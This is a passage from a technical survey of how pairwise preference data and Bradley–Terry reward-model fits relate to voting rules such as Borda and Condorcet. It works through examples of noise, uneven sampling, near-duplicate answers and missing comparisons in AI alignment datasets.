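Suppose there are ten alternatives, and 89 per cent of people rank a first and b second, while the other 11 per cent rank b first and a last. Alternative a wins 0.89 of its comparisons with every rival, so its Borda score is 0.89. Alternative b wins only 0.11 of its comparisons with a but all of its comparisons with the other eight, so its Borda score is (0.11 + 8)/9, or about 0.90, and a comes second even though 89 per cent of people rank it first. If the other eight alternatives are evenly matched among themselves, the Bradley–Terry fit predicts that a wins about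 47 per cent of its comparisons with b, when it actually wins 89 per cent.

This worst case requires all of a's supporters to rank b second and all of a's opponents to rank a last. As the number of alternatives grows, people can rank a and b further apart, so the limit approaches 100 per cent.

The limit also assumes that each person's choices follow a ranking. People who choose by comparing several attributes may not follow one, and the fit can then rank an alternative below one that it always beats. Suppose that, with five alternatives, a always beats b and beats each of the other three by 51 to 49, while b always beats those three. Consistent rankings can't produce these results, because anyone who ranks a above b and b above the other three must also rank a above those three. Here a is the Condorcet winner, but its Borda score is 0.63 and b's is 0.75, so the fit places b first.

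### What a Borda ranking guarantees

The two win rates in each pair add up to one, so the average Borda score across all alternatives is one half. A Condorcet winner's win rates all exceed one half, so its Borda score, which is the average of those rates, is also above one half. It therefore can't come last in the fitted ranking.

A Condorcet winner can still finish second to last. Suppose there are ten alternatives, and 51 per cent of people rank *a* first while 49 per cent rank it last. Everybody ranks *z* below the other eight, which are evenly matched. Then *a* has a Borda score of 0.51 and *z* has about 0.05. Each of the other eight wins 0.49 of its comparisons with *a*, all of those with *z*, and half of those with the other seven, for an average of about 0.55. So *a* finishes ninth even though a majority ranks it first, because its wins are all narrow and the eight above it each have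 one overwhelming win.

By the same reasoning, an alternative that loses to all others cannot come first, because its win rates are all below one half and its Borda score is therefore below average. In Borda's example of 21 electors, candidate A wins the plurality vote but would lose to either rival head to head, and has the lowest Borda score, 0.38.

Borda's method also respects unanimity. If everyone prefers a to b, everyone gives a more points, so a ranks higher.

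Agreement with majorities is a stronger requirement. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) defines *pairwise majority consistency* as the requirement that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule must return it. The paper reports that in 2020 Ritesh Noothigattu, Dominik Peters and Ariel Procaccia studied maximum-likelihood rules with a free score for each alternative, and found that the Bradley–Terry fit respected unanimity but could violate pairwise majority consistency. Those results depended heavily on some pairs having more comparisons than others. In the population of three groups, the violation occurs even when every pair is compared equally often, because the majorities form the ranking abc and the fit returns bac.

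### When the Condorcet winner always comes first

Single-peaked and single-crossing preferences rule out cycles but don't prevent this failure, since the three groups satisfy both conditions. The conditions that prevent it involve the size of the win rates as well as the direction of each majority.

In the simplest case, the Bradley–Terry model is correct. The fitted scores then reproduce every win rate, so the alternative with the highest score beats all the others.

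Strong stochastic transitivity is a weaker condition that is still sufficient. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) gives a short proof. Let a be the Condorcet winner, b any rival and c any third alternative. If b beats c, the condition requires a to beat c at least as often as b does, because a beats b. If b does not beat c, its win rate against c is at most one half, which is less than a's. Either way, a does at least as well as b against every third alternative. Since a also beats b directly, a has the higher Borda score.

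In the population of three groups, a wins 0.6 of its comparisons with b, and b wins 0.9 of its comparisons with c. Strong stochastic transitivity would require a to win at least 0.9 of its comparisons with c, but it wins only 0.6. An analyst can check for this violation in the pairwise matrix without knowing anything about the groups.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition on utilities instead. They write each person's utility for an alternative as the alternative's average utility plus a deviation. If the deviations are independent across alternatives and all have the same distribution, the fit ranks alternatives by average utility. They also require that small differences between deviations can occur in either direction, which excludes some unusual distributions.

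The win rate p(a,b) is then the same increasing function of the difference in average utility between a and b for every pair. The alternative with the highest average utility therefore beats every rival and has a higher win rate than any rival against third alternatives, so it is both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner.

The assumption is plausible when the deviations are errors of judgement, but much less so when they reflect lasting differences between people. In the population of three groups, 60 per cent of people like a best and 40 per cent like it least, while nobody ranks b last. Opinions of a are more spread out than opinions of b, so the deviations cannot have the same distribution. Independence is also doubtful for chatbot answers, because someone who likes one long answer is likely to like other long ones too.

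### Scores computed from shared features

All the guarantees so far require that fitting can change each alternative's score without changing the others. Fitting a reward model can't do this, because the model computes every answer's score by applying the same formula to that answer's features.

Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, in which each alternative has fixed numerical features, its score is a weighted sum of them, and only the weights are fitted. This corresponds to a reward model that trains one final layer on fixed features from a language model. In their setting, each voter also ranks the alternatives by a weighted sum of these features, using their own weights.

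They prove that fitting such scores by the Bradley–Terry method can violate unanimity as well as pairwise majority consistency, even with complete rankings from everyone and equal numbers of comparisons. The result also holds for a broad class of other convex loss functions, so switching to another penalty for wrong predictions in that class does not solve the problem. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) identify an incorrect value in the proof but note that correcting it restores the result.

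A fitted score can reverse a preference that everyone shares, as in this small example based on a construction from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026). Suppose four answers have two features, helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair, raters choose the more helpful answer in two thirds of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other third. The data do not record which criterion a rater used. The last column gives the Bradley–Terry fit when the score must be a weighted sum of the two features.

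| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | −5 | 0.87 |
| b | 1 | −2 | 0.46 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

Answer d is slightly better than c on both features, so it wins every comparison with c, but it gets a lower score than c. The fitted weights are about −0.56 for helpfulness and −0.51 for harmlessness, so the model lowers an answer's score for being more helpful or more harmless. With free scores, d would tie with b for second place, well ahead of c.

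The negative weights come from the other five pairs. Raters split two to one on each of them, so the best fit has moderate score gaps between a, b and the two lower answers, and very large gaps would fit badly. The same two weights must produce all these gaps, and negative weights come closest. The comparison of c and d has almost no influence because their features are so similar. Even weights of 1 on both features would raise the predicted chance that d beats c to only 50.5 per cent.

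Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget. When voters disagree, large score gaps worsen the fit, so fitting limits the gaps and allocates them to the pairs with the greatest influence. Those are pairs whose features differ a lot, or whose differences point in a direction that many other comparisons share. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that an explicit limit on the size of the weights can reverse a preference even with a single voter whose choices are perfectly consistent.

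Unanimity can fail even with a more flexible formula. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree, and for scores computed by a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. Three voters and two features are enough to produce a failure. The number of alternatives in the polynomial example grows with the degree, from four for a weighted sum to 112 for degree ten. The data in these examples were constructed to match the formula's limits exactly, so they don't show how often a large reward model reverses a unanimous preference.

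Choosing the comparisons differently can help. Under some further assumptions, Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a weighted-sum score respects unanimity if the feature differences between compared alternatives are all equally large and point in all directions equally often. The example with four answers does not meet this condition, because the feature difference between a and c is about 400 times that between c and d. Even when the condition is met, the fit can go against a majority.

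As another remedy, Ge and colleagues consider replacing each win rate with the majority's verdict before fitting. This restores pairwise majority consistency whenever a weighted sum can produce the majority ranking, but it counts a 51 per cent majority as much as a unanimous one. They prove that any rule that returns a weighted-sum score using only the direction of each majority violates unanimity for some population. They then construct a rule that satisfies both requirements. It considers only rankings that respect unanimity and that a weighted sum can produce, and among those it favours alternatives that win many majority comparisons.

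### When a weighted sum can satisfy the majorities

Sometimes no choice of weights can rank the Condorcet winner first. If three alternatives have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a weighted sum can never put the middle one first. Nasipuri and colleagues give a general test, which subtracts the loser's features from the winner's for each pair on which the score should agree with the majority. Suitable weights exist unless some combination of these differences, with multipliers that are never negative and not all zero, adds up to zero. Such a combination rules out suitable weights because they would have to give each difference a positive score, but the combination's score is zero. In the example, the middle alternative's differences from its two rivals are 1 and −1, which add up to zero.

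With enough features, the obstacle disappears. Nasipuri and colleagues show that a weighted sum of d features can produce any ranking of m alternatives if m is at most d + 1 and the features are in general position (with no coincidences such as three points on one line). The weights can then produce any set of score differences, so the Bradley–Terry fit is the same as with free scores. The fitted ranking is again a Borda ranking, so it respects unanimity but can still put a Condorcet winner second.

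Fitting may not produce suitable weights even when they exist. In the example with four answers, a weight of 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness would rank them a, b, d, c, which agrees with every majority, including the unanimous preference for d over c. But the likelihood is higher at the negative weights, so fitting produces those instead.

Adding features also cannot make the model fit a majority cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes three answers that beat one another in a circle, each by two to one. If the features don't distinguish two of the answers, the model must give them the same score, although people prefer one to the other. If the features distinguish all three, the model would need a score gap of 0.69 at each step around the circle, but the gaps around any circle add up to zero.

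In experiments with jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues often found the smallest total error at an intermediate number of features. But if the larger set of features contains the smaller one, it can reproduce every score the smaller set allows, so the extra features cannot worsen the best possible fit to the data. Any increase in error must then come from limits on the score function or from its training.

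Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often the fit goes wrong on real preferences. They used rankings from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements to help groups find common ground. Five people ranked four statements on each question. For each trial, the researchers sampled 500 questions, with 2,000 statements in total, and used 768 features to represent each statement together with its question. They compared the Bradley–Terry fit with their own method, which chooses weights by directly penalising disagreement with unanimous and majority preferences.

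| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry weighted sum | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Nasipuri and colleagues' method | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The low figures for their method show that some weights agree with nearly all the majorities. They do not show that those weights would do better on new statements, because the method chose weights to match the same preferences that the researchers then counted. The 2.24 per cent for the Bradley–Terry fit must come from the shared features or from incomplete optimisation, since a fit with free scores and complete rankings never reverses a unanimous preference. The 22.71 per cent for the same fit may also include majorities that a Borda ranking would have reversed, but separating these would require a free-score fit to the same data.

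## When do pooled win rates misstate what most people prefer?

An analyst can avoid the errors of a fitted score by reading majorities directly from the pairwise matrix. This works if p(a,b) exceeds one half exactly when more people prefer a to b than b to a. That condition holds whenever people choose without noise and the same mix of people judges every pair. If either assumption fails, the matrix can show a majority for the alternative that most people like less. Even an accurate matrix omits information that some voting rules require, such as how many people rank each alternative first.

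### Noise that depends on strength of preference

Noise cannot reverse a majority if everyone errs at the same rate and that rate is below one half. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer a to b, and everyone picks the alternative they like less one time in five. Then a wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 of the comparisons, so it keeps its majority but by a smaller margin.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, people err more often when they value the two alternatives almost equally. Suppose the 60 per cent prefer a only slightly and choose it 55 per cent of the time, while the other 40 per cent strongly prefer b and choose a only 5 per cent of the time. Then

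p(a,b) = 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.35.

So b wins by 65 to 35, although most people prefer a. Collecting more comparisons would only measure the 0.35 more precisely.

Each group adds its size times its own margin to the pooled majority margin. The larger group chooses a by 55 to 45, so it adds 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 for a. The smaller group chooses b by 95 to 5, so it adds 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.36 for b. A nearly indifferent group has little effect, however large it is. If the majority chooses a by 55 to 45 and the minority always chooses b, a minority of just over 9 per cent is enough for b to win the pooled comparison.

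The pooled margin doesn't measure average utility either, because the Bradley–Terry model's logistic function flattens as utility gaps grow. Here the smaller group's utility gap (2.9) is about 15 times the larger group's (0.2), but its margin is only nine times as large. Pooled win rates therefore weight slight preferences roughly in proportion to their strength, but give each person's strong preference about the same weight, however strong it is.

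Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this flattening to construct a population in which every pooled win rate is exactly one half. A small minority values one alternative, *a*, very highly and the rest not at all. The majority slightly prefers every other alternative to *a*. Everyone is indifferent between the other alternatives. With the figures above, about 9 per cent of people almost always choose *a*, and the other 91 per cent choose its rival 55 per cent of the time. The matrix shows a perfect tie, although 91 per cent of people prefer any other alternative to *a*. It also doesn't show that *a* has the highest average utility, about five times that of any other alternative if the minority's utility gap is 10 and the majority's is 0.2. Whether such strong preferences should count for more is a question of values, but in either case the tie does not mean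 that equal numbers of people prefer each alternative.

In principle, one could count how many people prefer each alternative by asking each person the same question many times and recording the alternative they chose more often. This takes many repetitions when preferences are slight. In the example with 60 and 40 per cent, each person would have to answer more than 90 times before a majority appeared to prefer a. The calculation also assumes that each answer is independent of the earlier ones, which is unlikely if people remember their last answer.

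People with no preference can also distort the win rate when the interface forces them to choose. If they pick at random, they shrink the margin but don't change which alternative leads. Suppose 35 per cent of people prefer a, 25 per cent prefer b and 40 per cent don't care. With random picks, a wins 55 per cent of comparisons. But if 70 per cent of the indifferent people pick b because it appears on the left, a wins only 47 per cent. Showing the alternatives in random order removes this bias, but not a habit of picking, say, the longer answer.

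### Different groups judging different pairs

Pooled win rates can also misstate the majority preference when everyone chooses without noise. Suppose 70 per cent of people hold a ≻ b ≻ c and 30 per cent hold c ≻ b ≻ a, so the majority ranking is a ≻ b ≻ c. If the people who compare a with c come mostly from the smaller group, c wins most of those comparisons even though 70 per cent of people prefer a.

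| Pair | Judges who hold abc | Judges who hold cba | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 70% | 30% | a wins 0.7 |
| b and c | 70% | 30% | b wins 0.7 |
| a and c | 20% | 80% | c wins 0.8 |

The pooled majorities now form a cycle, even though there are only two groups and neither is noisy. An analyst could notice the problem in this case because the three win rates sum to 2.2, and the sum can't exceed 2 for any fixed population of rankings.

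A milder imbalance can't be detected this way. If the smaller group supplied 60 per cent of the judges for a and c, c would beat a at a rate of 0.6, and the three win rates would sum to exactly 2. The same win rates would come from a population of 40 per cent abc, 30 per cent bca and 30 per cent cab, with the same mix judging every pair. The cycle in that population is real, so the matrix alone is not enough to tell a real cycle from one created by the sampling.

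Uneven sampling can also hide a cycle. In Condorcet's population of three equal groups, c beats a by two to one. If the abc group supplied 60 per cent of the judges for that pair, a would win it by 60 to 40 and look like a Condorcet winner.

An analyst who knows each judge's group can correct the imbalance. The method is to compute the win rate within each group and then average these rates using the groups' shares of the population:

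p(a,c) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

Equivalently, each comparison gets a weight equal to its group's share of the population divided by the group's share of the sample. For the pair a and c, these weights are 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for the abc group and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for the cba group. The corrected majorities follow the ranking abc.

The correction works only if the analyst knows the true size of each group and the members who judged a pair are typical of their group. Large weights also make the result depend on few people. Out of 100 comparisons of a with c, the 20 from the abc group carry 70 per cent of the weight in the corrected figure. If nobody from that group had judged the pair, weighting could not supply the group's preference. Above all, the analyst can correct only for groups that were recorded. Weighting by age, for example, will not help if the judges' preferences depend on their politics.

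This problem is closely related to Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. Suppose two groups of equal size compare a with c and b with c, and their choices are noisy.

| | a against c | b against c |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate in the first group | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Win rate in the second group | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Share of judges from the first group | 20% | 80% |
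| Pooled win rate | 0.42 | 0.68 |

In both groups, a does better against c than b does, but the pooled win rates favour b by a wide margin. This is because most judges who compared a with c came from the second group, which likes c, while most who compared b with c came from the first. Weighting the two groups equally gives win rates against c of 0.6 for a and 0.5 for b.

Simpson's paradox cannot occur within a single pair. The pooled win rate of a over c is a weighted average of the groups' rates, so if every group prefers a to c, the pooled majority does too, whatever the weights. The paradox arises only when someone compares results from two pairs. Borda and Bradley–Terry scores involve such comparisons, because the scores of a and b depend partly on their records against other alternatives.

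The criterion behind a choice can vary between pairs in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues found this in Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Most prompts in the helpfulness half were ordinary questions, while most in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke a harmful answer. The criterion could therefore be inferred from the prompt, and a reward model trained on both halves learned to score responses to each kind of prompt by the corresponding criterion.

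The original dataset violates the assumption that the same mix of contexts lies behind every pair, although its prompts revealed the missing context. To study a criterion that was actually hidden, the researchers had GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the original criterion, its choices matched the human ones 63 per cent of the time.

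Chatbot leaderboards can have the same problem, because visitors write their own prompts. If many programmers visit when a new chatbot appears, its early comparisons will involve more programming than those of older chatbots.

### Different populations behind the same matrix

Now suppose that people choose without noise and the same mix of people judges every pair. The matrix is then accurate, but it still does not show how many people rank a Condorcet winner first, and the possible range can be wide. For example, both of these populations produce p(a,b) = p(a,c) = 0.6 and p(b,c) = 0.5.

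| Ranking | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 30% | 10% |
| acb | 30% | 10% |
| bac | – | 40% |
| cab | – | 40% |
| bca | 20% | – |
| cba | 20% | – |

In the first population, 60 per cent of people rank a first and 40 per cent rank it last. In the second, 20 per cent rank a first, 40 per cent rank b first and 40 per cent rank c first, and everyone who does not rank a first ranks it second. Both populations have a as their Condorcet winner, although it is a divisive majority favourite in the first and, in the second, a compromise that would come last in an ordinary election.

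The two populations give the largest and smallest shares of people who can rank a first under these win rates. Forty per cent of people prefer b to a, and 40 per cent prefer c to a. The share who rank a first is 60 per cent if these are the same people and 20 per cent if they are different people. With three or more rivals, a Condorcet winner that beats each of them by 60 to 40 may be nobody's first choice, because the people who prefer some rival to it can make up the whole population.

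The matrix doesn't determine average utility either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two alternatives and two equally common contexts. Alternative a is always worth 0. In one population, b is worth 3 in the first context and −1 in the second, for an average of 1. In the other, b is worth 1 and −3, for an average of −1. Each alternative wins half the comparisons in both populations, so an analyst can't tell from the data which one has the higher average.

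Bradley–Terry noise makes choices depend on utility gaps, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity. In their survey of AI alignment, Halpern and colleagues trace this to the curved function that turns utility gaps into choice probabilities. If the function were linear, the average choice probability would determine the average gap. With any other function, two populations can have the same win rates but different average utilities, even with only two alternatives.

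### Voting rules that need only the matrix

The two populations show that the pairwise matrix is not enough to apply *plurality*, the rule that ranks alternatives by first choices. Borda's method needs only the matrix, as do several other rules. Copeland's rule counts how many rivals each alternative beats, minimax ranks each alternative by its worst result against any rival, and Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes. Social choice theorists call these *C2 rules*, after a classification Peter Fishburn published in 1977. They avoid the ambiguity about first choices, but if noise or uneven sampling has distorted the matrix, their results are based on the distorted figures.

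Among rules that award points by position, only Borda's can be computed from the matrix, apart from changes of scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with two voters. Suppose one ranks b ≻ a ≻ c and the other c ≻ a ≻ b, so every pair is tied at one vote each. If their rankings are instead a ≻ b ≻ c and c ≻ b ≻ a, every pair is still tied, but a and b have traded places.

Let first, second and third place earn x, y and z points. With the original rankings, a gets 2y and b gets x + z. After the change, a gets x + z and b gets 2y. A rule that uses only the matrix must treat the two cases alike, so 2y must equal x + z. The gap in points between first and second place must therefore equal the gap between second and third. With more alternatives, the same argument applies to any three neighbouring positions, so all the gaps must be equal, which gives Borda's points.

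Asking people to rank more than two alternatives at a time lets an analyst compute more voting rules. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz, 2024) identifies which rules that assign points by rank can be computed when the analyst knows exactly how the population ranks every set of t alternatives out of m. With pairs, the points must change linearly with rank. With sets of three, they may also follow a quadratic curve, and each further alternative in the set raises the permitted degree by one. Plurality, which gives one point for first place and none for the rest, can be computed only when people rank all m alternatives together.

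Knowing how people rank every set of nine alternatives out of ten does not always reveal which of the ten has the most first choices. In the worst case, no procedure can do better than a random guess among the ten. The same limitation applies to instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first choices.

The proof uses two populations of voters. In the first, each voter ranks a and b next to each other, with a random set of the other alternatives above them. The voter puts a above b if that set has an even number of members, and b above a if it has an odd number. Zero is even, so voters with nothing above a and b rank a first, and nobody ranks b first. In the second population the rule is reversed, so some voters rank b first and none rank a first. The populations can be told apart only by knowing whether the number of alternatives above a and b is odd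 or even. If a question leaves out any of the other alternatives, the missing one could be above or below a and b, and the two populations give identical answers.

### Asking the same question twice

If the analyst cannot settle a question from the matrix, they need a different kind of data. Knowing which answers came from the same person often helps, even without the person's name or group.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, study what repeated questions can reveal. A win rate of one half could mean that everyone chooses at random, that half the people firmly prefer each alternative, or that nobody has a preference and the interface forces a choice. They prove that anonymous choices cannot distinguish these cases. A win rate of 0.6 is just as ambiguous, because it could arise when 20 per cent of people prefer a and the rest have no preference and pick at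 random.

Allowing people to answer "no preference" reveals how many have none. Asking the same person the same question twice can help separate momentary noise from lasting disagreement. A person's own margin is their chance of choosing a minus their chance of choosing b, and its variance across people measures lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues prove that two different people give different answers more often than one person asked twice, by exactly half this variance. The gap is zero if everyone has the same tastes and the same noise.

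Saravanan and colleagues simulated momentary noise, lasting disagreement and absence of preference so that all three produced matching win rates. A procedure given only anonymous choices did little better than chance at telling them apart. One that was also given repeated answers and "no preference" answers identified all three reliably.

But asking twice does not always reveal which alternative most people prefer. The first population below is the earlier example of a slight majority and a strong minority.

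| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| People who prefer a | 60%, choosing a 55% of the time | 40%, choosing a 65% of the time |
| People who prefer b | 40%, choosing a 5% of the time | 60%, choosing a 15% of the time |
| Pooled win rate of a | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Two different people disagree | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| One person asked twice disagrees | 33.5% | 33.5% |

Most people prefer a in the first population and b in the second, but all three statistics are the same in both. Two answers per person determine only the mean and variance of people's margins, and neither depends directly on how many margins are positive. A third answer per person would distinguish the populations, but only by a small difference, since about 10.0 per cent of people would choose a all three times in the first and 11.2 per cent in the second.

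How long people take to answer may be easier to measure. Halpern and colleagues note that response times can carry information about how strongly people prefer an option, which the choice itself omits.

### Asking about two different pairs

Two comparisons from the same person can also involve different pairs, and these can distinguish the two populations that share a matrix. If each person compares a with b and then a with c, and choices are noiseless, those who pick a both times are exactly those who rank it first. They make up 60 per cent of one population and 20 per cent of the other.

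In the population where every win rate is one half, Gölz and colleagues point out that a rule could also use the correlations between one person's answers to find the alternative that the small minority loves. With the figures used earlier, that alternative wins both of its comparisons with two different rivals about 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for any other alternative.

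With many alternatives, two comparisons per person cover only a few of them, and the proof about first choices rules out a general solution. Results that recover the whole population from so few answers therefore need assumptions that link the alternatives to one another. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, again assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an alternative's features. They make three further assumptions:

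- Everyone's list of weights has the same overall length, so nobody cares more about the choices as a whole than anyone else.
- Tastes vary smoothly across the population instead of being concentrated on a few exact combinations of weights.
- For any direction in the space of features, the questioner can find two alternatives that differ in that direction.

Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the average weights, and from them the alternative with the highest average utility. Suppose each person judges a pair whose features differ in a random direction. Subtracting the loser's features from the winner's and scaling the result to length one gives a vector that, averaged over the pairs a person could be shown, points along that person's weights. Since everyone's weights have the same length, averaging these vectors over people gives the direction of the population's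 average weights. The proof that comparisons cannot identify average utility in general doesn't apply here, because it relies on utilities of different strengths, which the first assumption excludes.

One comparison per person cannot show how much people differ. Suppose the features are humour and detail. In one population, people's weights on these features point evenly in all directions. In another, half the people like both features, and the other half dislike both to the same degree. In each population, every taste has an equally common opposite, so every comparison splits evenly. If each person instead compares two pairs, one differing only in humour and the other only in detail, a quarter of the first population and about half of the second choose both the funnier and the more detailed answer.

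Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of weights, however many features there are. This also holds for noisy choices that follow a Bradley–Terry model. One comparison per person is enough if people also report whether their preference is strong, meaning the utility gap exceeds a fixed threshold.

Collecting more anonymous comparisons does not make up for missing information about the annotators. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that without this information, no method that minimises an average loss over the data can estimate how much utility gaps vary across people, however large the dataset is. These methods include maximum likelihood.

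### Asking for the best of three

Another option is to show people three alternatives and ask for the best. This needs no link between one person's answers. With three alternatives in total, it reveals the first choices directly, and combining it with pairwise data gives the share of every ranking. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, use the formula

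share who hold a ≻ b ≻ c = p(b,c) − share who choose b as the best of three.

Everyone who prefers b to c either ranks b first or has the ranking abc, so the share of abc is the share who prefer b to c minus the share who choose b as the best of three. In the first of the two populations with the same matrix, 20 per cent choose b, so the share of abc is 50 − 20 = 30 per cent. In the second, 40 per cent choose b, so it is 50 − 40 = 10 per cent. Both figures match the table.

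For more than three alternatives, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues assume that people's utilities follow a joint normal distribution, in which the utilities of different alternatives may be correlated. Pairwise win rates cannot identify these correlations, and infinitely many versions of the model fit any given matrix of win rates. In the simplest case, all alternatives have the same average utility, and every comparison splits evenly whatever the correlations are.

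Best-of-three choices identify all the averages and correlations, up to changes that affect nobody's choices, such as adding the same amount to every utility. The proof recovers the model for each set of three alternatives, then joins the sets through the pairs they share. It depends heavily on the normal distribution, which has a single peak and may not fit a population made up of a few sharply separated groups. The formula for ranking shares does not need a normal distribution, but it counts the rankings behind people's choices at the moment they choose. If people with weak preferences often choose against them, the shares will include those errors.

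## How do the choice of pairs and the number of labels change the result?

The Bradley–Terry fit ranks alternatives by Borda score if the data contain every pair equally often, but real datasets rarely do. Chatbot developers mostly compare answers that their chatbot already tends to give, and a leaderboard collects more votes on some chatbots than on others. The fitted ranking can change with the number of comparisons behind each win rate, even if the win rates stay the same.

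### Drawing some alternatives more often

Suppose the analyst draws the two alternatives for each comparison independently and skips any draw that pairs an alternative with itself. Let q(a) be a's share of the draws. A pair a, b then appears in proportion to q(a) × q(b), and the fitted scores rank the alternatives by a weighted Borda score:

B(a) = Σ q(x) × p(a,x), summed over all alternatives x, with p(a,a) counted as ½.

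Halpern and colleagues state the theorem in this general form. The weighted Borda score of a is the chance that a random person prefers a to a randomly drawn alternative. The proof is the same as for equal draws because the weights q(x) do not depend on which alternative is being scored.

In the population of three groups (60 per cent abc, 30 per cent bca and 10 per cent cba), the scores of a and b are

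B(a) = 0.5q(a) + 0.6q(b) + 0.6q(c)

B(b) = 0.4q(a) + 0.5q(b) + 0.9q(c).

Since the three shares add up to 1, the difference B(a) − B(b) simplifies to 0.1 − 0.4q(c). So a comes first exactly when c makes up less than a quarter of the draws, and b comes first when c makes up more, regardless of how a and b divide the rest. The table gives the scores for an equal split between a and b.

| Share of draws that are c | B(a) | B(b) | B(c) | First |
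|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.555 | 0.495 | 0.275 | a |
| 25% | 0.563 | 0.563 | 0.313 | tie |
| 33% | 0.567 | 0.600 | 0.333 | b |
| 50% | 0.575 | 0.675 | 0.375 | b |

Each person's preferences are the same in every row. Alternative b leads because it beats c by a wider margin than a does, so its lead disappears when few comparisons include c.

If the pairs don't come from independent draws, no single set of weights applies to every alternative. For this population, the first-order conditions still give an exact rule. Let n(a,b) be the number of comparisons between a and b, and so on. Then a comes first when

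n(a,b)/n(a,c) + n(a,b)/n(b,c) > 3.

With 100 comparisons of each pair, the left side is 2 and b comes first. If the number of comparisons of a with b rises to 160 and the other pairs stay at 100, the left side becomes 3.2 and a comes first.

A Condorcet winner still cannot come last, however uneven the number of labels per pair is. If it had the lowest score, the model would predict that it wins at most half of its comparisons with each opponent. But it wins more than half against each, so raising its score would improve the fit.

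### Near-duplicates

Adding copies of an alternative has the same effect as drawing it more often. Suppose the analyst adds two exact copies of b to the three alternatives and draws all five equally often. The share of c falls to a fifth, and a overtakes b by 0.58 to 0.56. Adding two copies of a instead would also put a first. Adding one copy of c instead would raise c's share to a half and widen b's lead.

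Social choice theorists call a rule *independent of clones* if adding copies of an alternative doesn't change the result. Nicolaus Tideman introduced the idea in 1987, and Borda's rule fails it. Clones arise naturally in comparisons of chatbot answers, because chatbots tend to give the same few answers in many wordings. A developer can merge exact copies before fitting, but paraphrases are harder to identify, and their number reflects the chatbot's habits more than what people want.

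Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define a version of the requirement that applies to near-duplicates. If a new answer is close enough to an existing one, the two must get nearly the same score, and no other score may change much. They prove that the standard fit fails this requirement and propose a weighted fit that meets it.

The weighted fit represents each answer as a point in a space of possible answers, usually with a language model's numerical embedding of the text. An answer's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. In the paper's example, the space is a square with sides of length 1 and answers at three of its corners.

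| Answer | Weight with three answers | Weight after adding a near-duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The answer at (1, 1) and its near-duplicate together weigh 0.42, not much more than the original did alone. The increase shrinks as the two get closer. The proof also assumes that nobody's utility changes abruptly between neighbouring points.

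The weighted fit still ranks answers by a weighted Borda score, but the weights come from geometry instead of the number of draws. In the population of three groups, it would put a first only if c represented less than a quarter of the space. The correction therefore stops near-duplicates from changing the winner but does not ensure that the Condorcet winner comes first. The result also depends on the embedding, the distance measure and the boundary of the space of possible answers. Halpern and colleagues point out that a developer no longer has to detect duplicates but must specify when two answers count as close.

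Procaccia and colleagues tried both fits on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, romance had the highest average score in the original data, but art overtook it once the researchers added near-duplicates. The averages from the weighted fit hardly changed. The researchers built the data to show the problem, and they say it can't be used to judge how common such near-duplicates are in practice.

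### Missing pairs

If the data contain no comparisons of a pair, the fit infers that pair's result from the other comparisons. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates this with Condorcet's cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. If the dataset has no comparisons of a with c, the remaining comparisons look like a consistent ranking, and the fit puts a first.

If each majority in the cycle is two to one, the fit puts a 0.69 points above b, and b 0.69 points above c. These scores reproduce both recorded win rates exactly, so checking the model against the data would not reveal a problem. But the scores also imply that a beats c in 80 per cent of comparisons, when c actually wins two thirds of them. Leaving out a different pair would put b or c first, and the alternative ranked first is always the one that would have lost the missing comparison.

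A missing pair can also help or harm a Condorcet winner. In the population of three groups, the outcome depends on which pair is missing.

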